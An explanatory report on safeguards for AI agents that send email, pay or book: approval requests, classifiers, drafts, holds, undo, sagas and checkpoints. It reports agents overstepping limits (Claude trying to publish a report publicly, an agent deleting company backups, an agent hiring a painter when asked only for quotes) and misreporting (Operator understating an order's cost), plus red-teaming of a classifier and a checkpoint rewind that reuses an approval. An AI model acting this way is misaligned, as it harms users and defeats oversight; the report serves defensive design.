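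There are reasons to discount these results a little. Anthropic published them to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own files, so they had less reason to read closely. A checker can also catch more unwanted actions simply by blocking more actions overall, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block, which suggests that auto mode does not constantly interrupt work.

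Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they approved each action, more than four times the testers' rate. They had the advantages of short, plain-language descriptions, no other work to do, and only 18 requests to answer. More than a third of the requests also contained something questionable, which probably kept them checking. Someone whose agent has handled 200 emails in a row without a problem has much less reason to read the next one.

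Suppose an agent must ask its user before sending any email, and two of the 200 emails it tries to send each month make commitments the user doesn't want. If the user catches 13.6% of these unwanted emails, the same rate as the testers, an average of about 1.7 would still go out each month, despite 200 interruptions. The testers' rate comes from coding and may not carry over to email, which is easier to read than a shell command, but the user would have to do far better than the testers for the interruptions to be worthwhile.

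Review by a model isn't subject to fatigue, but it can also miss unwanted actions. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples designed to defeat it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of these examples. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic describes an incident at its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Anthropic built auto mode's classifier to stop leaks similar to this one. None of the company's published tests measures whether the classifier would stop an email that accepts a painter's quote. Such an email destroys nothing and may look like an ordinary reply.

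Asking less often should help people pay attention to the requests that remain. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that an agent take low-risk actions alone, notify someone about medium-risk ones, and wait for approval only when an action is high-risk or irreversible. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent finish the safe part of a task first and ask immediately before the risky step. The text, price and recipient are usually known by then, so the user can judge the actual order or email rather than a plan for one.

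### What an approval request should show

An approval request such as "Reply to the painter?" is nearly useless when the reply would bind the user. Ana, whose agent hired a painter when she had asked only for quotes, might well have approved it because she expected the reply to be a question about paint. The table lists what an approval request would need to show her and Ben.

| Information | Ana's reply to the painter | Ben's resignation |
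|---|---|---|
| Exact text | "That works for me, please go ahead", shown with the quote it answers | The whole letter, including his last day |
| Recipient | The painter | His manager and anyone copied in |
| Identity used | Ana's personal email account | Ben's work email account |
| Cost | $2,400 | His salary after the notice period |
| Can it be withdrawn? | Probably only if the painter agrees | Usually only if his employer agrees |

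Ana needs to see the painter's message as well as the exact text of her agent's reply, because the reply contains neither a price nor the word "accept". Showing the recipient and identity can help people catch mistakes like the one that sent Shane Mac's bank report to his colleagues. An approval request that named the company's Slack channel and its members would have given him a chance to notice that it wasn't his private group.

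Published guidance covers most of this list. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon's design advice for software teams, recommends describing the change, its possible consequences, the specific items it affects and whether the user can reverse it. It also recommends a button that names the act, such as "Delete". AWS adds the agent's reasoning and a history of what it has done so far. OpenAI tells developers to state what sensitive data the agent will share, who will receive it and why. None of them specifically recommends showing which account or name the agent will use, perhaps because designers assume the user knows. That assumption is risky when an agent is connected to both a personal and a work account.

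There is very little evidence on whether any of these details changes what people approve. The guidance reports no experiments. Yan's requests showed the relevant data, recipient or amount, but every group saw the same descriptions, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Most of the students who watched OpenClaw email a professor wanted a preview, but that doesn't show whether they would catch a mistake in one. The testers in Anthropic's study saw the exact command and usually approved it anyway, so exact text alone doesn't protect someone who finds it hard to read or has stopped reading. None of these studies tested the effect of information about the sending identity or the chance of withdrawal.

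A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the details shown in an approval request help people catch unwanted actions. Researchers could give people a week of realistic requests to approve emails, include one email that accepts an offer they don't want, and randomly vary whether the request for that email shows the full text, the price or a warning that they can't take the acceptance back.

Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should fill in the approval request from the tool call, because the agent may misdescribe the action, as Operator did when it understated the cost of Fowler's eggs. If the agent changes the text or recipient after the user approves, the software should ask again. AWS also recommends a time limit after which a request goes to another reviewer or falls back to a safe default, which for a resignation would be not sending it.

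The amount of detail in an approval request also affects what the user can argue afterwards. If Ana had approved "Reply to the painter?", she could claim that she had authorised a reply but not an acceptance, although the painter would still have her email. If she had clicked "Accept quote" after seeing the quote, the reply and the $2,400, she could hardly claim that the agent had acted without her.

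## How drafts, delays and undo make agent actions reversible

When an agent requests approval, the user has to judge an action before seeing its result. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting the agent act first and having the user check the outcome, because people can often judge a result more easily than the code or command that produces it. Their software, also called GoEx, relies on undo for actions that can be reversed and on "damage confinement" for those that can't. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it, or risk a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account.

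GoEx takes each undo command from a developer's list or asks a language model to write it. It then records whether the undo worked, so the model should be wrong about each kind of action at most once. One failed undo may be acceptable for a file, but it is enough to lose a payment. One of GoEx's examples of undo is deleting a Slack message, which doesn't help if colleagues have already read it.

Later systems kept undo for the user's own files and records, but several hold back messages and payments instead of trying to reverse them. In *CoAgent* (2026), which coordinates several agents, each tool saves the information needed to undo an action before taking it. Tools that send external mail or make payments are labelled "unrecoverable", and the software blocks them until agents earlier in the queue have finished. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks,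 calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing outside effects is rarer still.

### Saving the earlier state

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a design in which the agent can only propose actions and a separate program carries them out. A component called Chronicle saves the earlier state:

1. The agent proposes to delete or overwrite a file, change a setting or write to a database.
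2. The separate program checks the proposal. If it passes, Chronicle copies the affected item.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. If the user or a monitoring alert later finds the change harmful, Chronicle puts the copy back.

The agent cannot access the program that contains Chronicle, so it should not be able to delete the copies the way the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's backups. Restoring a copy can still erase a colleague's later work. Fokou also accepts that Chronicle may be unable to reverse sent emails and published messages, and recommends that a person approve irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

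A system can also make the agent work on a copy. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a "shadow" version of the user's files, and the real files change only after the whole task passes a check. The system can undo the task by discarding the shadow version. In 15 trials where an agent's step had gone wrong, this took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15.

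### Compensating actions

Some actions, such as booking the last room in a hotel, have to take effect immediately. For these, agent developers have borrowed the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 for database jobs too long to run as a single all-or-nothing transaction. A saga splits the job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

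Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to a trip from San Francisco to Germany. The agents book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, the sequence is:

book flight → book Berlin hotel → book train → Cologne hotel fails → cancel train → cancel Berlin hotel → cancel flight

Suppose cancelling costs $20 for the train, $50 for the hotel and $200 for the flight. Cancelling all three would cost the user $270 and leave them with no trip, so the agents should look for another hotel in Cologne before they cancel anything.

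A basic saga compensates only when a step fails. When Clara's agent booked her a flight for Friday instead of Saturday, the booking succeeded, so a basic saga would have left it alone. SagaLLM adds separate validators that compare each booking with the plan, and a failed check can also trigger cancellation. A validator might have caught the wrong date, but Clara's ticket was non-refundable, so the saga would have had no useful compensating action to run. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning exercises, such as coordinating a family's Thanksgiving dinner, so their results don't show how often real cancellations succeed.

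### Holding an action before release

An action that the agent has not yet released needs no compensating step to reverse it. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes fixed delays from delays that last until someone acknowledges the action. With a fixed delay, the software queues the message, tells the user what is waiting, and sends it when the time runs out unless the user cancels. Gmail's "Undo Send" works this way, with a delay of up to 30 seconds.

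The user's later messages can also cancel a queued action. In *Proactive AI* (2026), a chat system schedules its replies in advance. If it has interview advice queued and the user mentions that the interview is off, it drops the advice. The system's messages go only to the user, but an agent could treat outgoing mail similarly. If Ben told his agent, "I've decided to stay", the agent could cancel a resignation letter still in the queue.

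Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, hold an action until the rest of the task has settled. Their example is a holiday booking:

1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. Atomix lets these through because it can cancel them.
2. The agent sends a confirmation email. Atomix keeps the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. If every reservation succeeds, Atomix releases the email. If one fails, it cancels the others and discards the email.

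The researchers tested several methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a step had failed or timed out, or because a check had rejected the task.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email given the wrong label | 300 |

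Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking all email. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on someone having labelled email as irreversible.

Atomix checks only that the task has settled, so it can release an action the user didn't want. If Ben's agent misunderstood him and set out to resign, the task would finish normally and Atomix would release the letter. Developers can add their own check before release, which could ask Ben for approval. Cordon already has a pre-release check, which examines the whole task. For example, it can stop a Slack message that summarises a log containing a password-like key, even though reading the log and posting a summary would each look harmless alone.

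When a task has two held messages, the software has to send one before the other. Suppose an agent is holding an acceptance of a new job and a resignation from the old one. If the resignation goes first and the acceptance then fails, Atomix can report what happened but cannot recall the resignation.

### Drafts that only the user can send

An agent can write an email and leave it in the user's drafts folder for the user to read, edit if necessary and send. This safeguard works only if the agent cannot send mail itself. Microsoft's programming interface for Outlook has separate permissions for writing drafts and sending mail, so a developer can grant only the first. Gmail's permission for managing drafts also allows sending, so the developer has to leave the send tool out of the agent's software.

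Some services offer a "dry run", which tests a command without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues propose that services use dry runs to show the user what an agent's action would change, then wait for approval. A shopping basket that the agent can fill but not pay for would also serve as a draft of a purchase.

Drafts and timed delays differ mainly in what happens if the user does nothing. A one-hour hold on Ben's Friday-evening resignation would have expired long before he looked on Monday, but a draft would still have been unsent. Ben would also have had to send the letter himself, which would have restored some of the pause that Fuller thought legal formalities provide. But an urgent message left as a draft can also go unsent all weekend.

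### What better planning cannot undo

Zhai and colleagues theorize that the penalty a user faces for changing their mind while an agent is working depends on the class of each action that conflicts with the new instructions.

| Class | Example | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Usually small |
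| Compensable | Booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Always more than zero |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

The main result is that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no algorithm can avoid the cost. This follows from the definitions, since a compensable action has no exact inverse. For example, if an airline charges a fee to cancel a ticket, using a more capable model doesn't remove the fee.

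Better planning can still help before the agent acts, by choosing a refundable ticket or leaving the booking until last. In the researchers' simulations, which used a scripted stand-in for a language model, the agent lost no completed work when the user's correction arrived before any compensable or irreversible action. When the correction arrived after all of these actions, the agent discarded an average of 2.10 steps with the researchers' method and 7.67 if it started again from scratch.

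Zhai and colleagues also give a formula for how many steps carry an unavoidable cost:

expected number of costly steps ≥ (1 − ρ) × n

Here n is the number of steps and ρ is the "reversibility ratio". For a ten-step task with a ratio of 0.7, the formula gives (1 − 0.7) × 10 = 3, so at least three steps should be costly on average.

The formula is reliable only if an agent spreads its steps evenly across its tools, because the paper defines ρ as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, not the share of steps. An agent with seven such tools and three others might use one of the seven to search nine times and one of the three to book once. Only one of its ten steps would then be impossible to undo or safely repeat, but the formula gives three.

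The formula gives the wrong count for one task in the paper's own benchmark, a 15-step event-planning task with a ratio of 0.25. It gives at least 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 costly steps, but the first eight steps are free, so at most seven can be costly. A developer who wants to know how exposed a user is should therefore count the costly steps in the plan. Even then, a booking costs the user extra only if they change their mind about it.

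### Restored agents that repeat their actions

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which record an agent's progress so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets what the agent knows, but it doesn't recall an email or return a payment. It can also make the agent act twice, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show with a transfer of $500:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
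2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent.
3. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid.
4. The agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank uses these numbers to detect duplicates, so it accepts the payment as new, and Bob has $1,000.

An ordinary program would normally retry with the same number, but a language model writes the request from scratch. In the researchers' tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't.

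Restoring a checkpoint can also revive an old approval. In another test, an employee obtained a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. The employee then rewound the agent to the moment after the approval and had it delete another customer's data. The second deletion worked in both attempts when the server kept no record of used approvals, and failed when the server kept one.

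Software can repeat actions even when no language model rewrites the request. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks, mostly with fixed programs in place of a model. CrewAI repeated completed actions after a restore, contrary to its documentation, and LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash. Khan also had several processes resume from one pending approval at the same time. In 36 of 40 test settings, the approved action ran once per process, so a single click on "Approve" could send the same email several times.

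Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions that isn't erased when the agent is restored to a checkpoint. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, the software would return the recorded result without paying again, and if the recipient had changed, it would block the call. They had not built this system, and their proposal relies on a language model to decide whether two requests mean the same thing. For payments, a simpler precaution is to have ordinary software create the reference number and store it outside the checkpoint. The bank could then recognise the retry, but most email recipients have no equivalent check.

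### Resignations, contracts, payments and posts

For acts that reach other people, most of the protection has to come before release.

| Act | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Keep it as a draft, or cancel it while it is queued | Ask the employer to agree to a withdrawal |
| Contract | Hold the acceptance until the user has seen the terms | Cancel if the terms, the law or the other party allows it |
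| Payment | Leave the order unpaid, or hold it briefly | Seek a refund, less any fee |
| Public post | Keep it as a draft, or schedule it for later | Delete and correct it, though readers will remember the original |

Saving the earlier state does little to reverse any of these actions. Restoring a snapshot of Ben's mailbox could remove the letter from his Sent folder, but it would still be in his manager's inbox. A delay makes a resignation or a post fully recoverable until the software releases it, but no method can fully recover it after someone has read it. A resignation may become unrecoverable even sooner, since an email can count as received before anyone opens it.

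A hold also helps only if the user learns of the action in time to stop it. A ten-minute hold with an alert would probably have let Geoffrey Fowler cancel his egg order. It would have done less to prevent the attack on Scott Shambaugh, because the agent's operator was not reviewing its posts.

### The cost of waiting

Cordon itself adds little delay. With every approval granted, it raised the average time for a set of risky tasks from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds, and it did not reduce success on two sets of ordinary tasks. But the approvals in that test followed a preset policy, and a real user who is asleep or in a meeting could take much longer to respond.

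Waiting can also stop the agent from finishing its work. Ana's agent can't compare quotes while its emails to the painters are still in a queue, so it would have to send each request before the whole task is complete. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that an agent that hangs can hold up other work until a time limit expires, which might be after a deadline.

Suppose an agent places 100 orders a month, and two are unwanted and cost the user $50 each. If holding every order for an hour lets the user cancel one of those two, the hold saves $50. If three other orders each lose a $10 discount during that hour, the hold costs $30 and is still worth having. If six do, it costs $60 and the user would be better off without it. These figures are invented, but the same calculation would usually favour a much longer wait for a resignation, because a weekend's delay may only move the last day of work back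 slightly.

Sellers can partly solve this problem, as airlines do when they hold a fare for 24 hours. Without such a hold, the software can end its delay shortly before the deadline and let the user choose in advance what happens if they don't reply. Most people would want the agent to pay an electricity bill due at midnight. But if a painter's quote expires at midnight, Ana would probably rather lose the quote than have her agent accept it.
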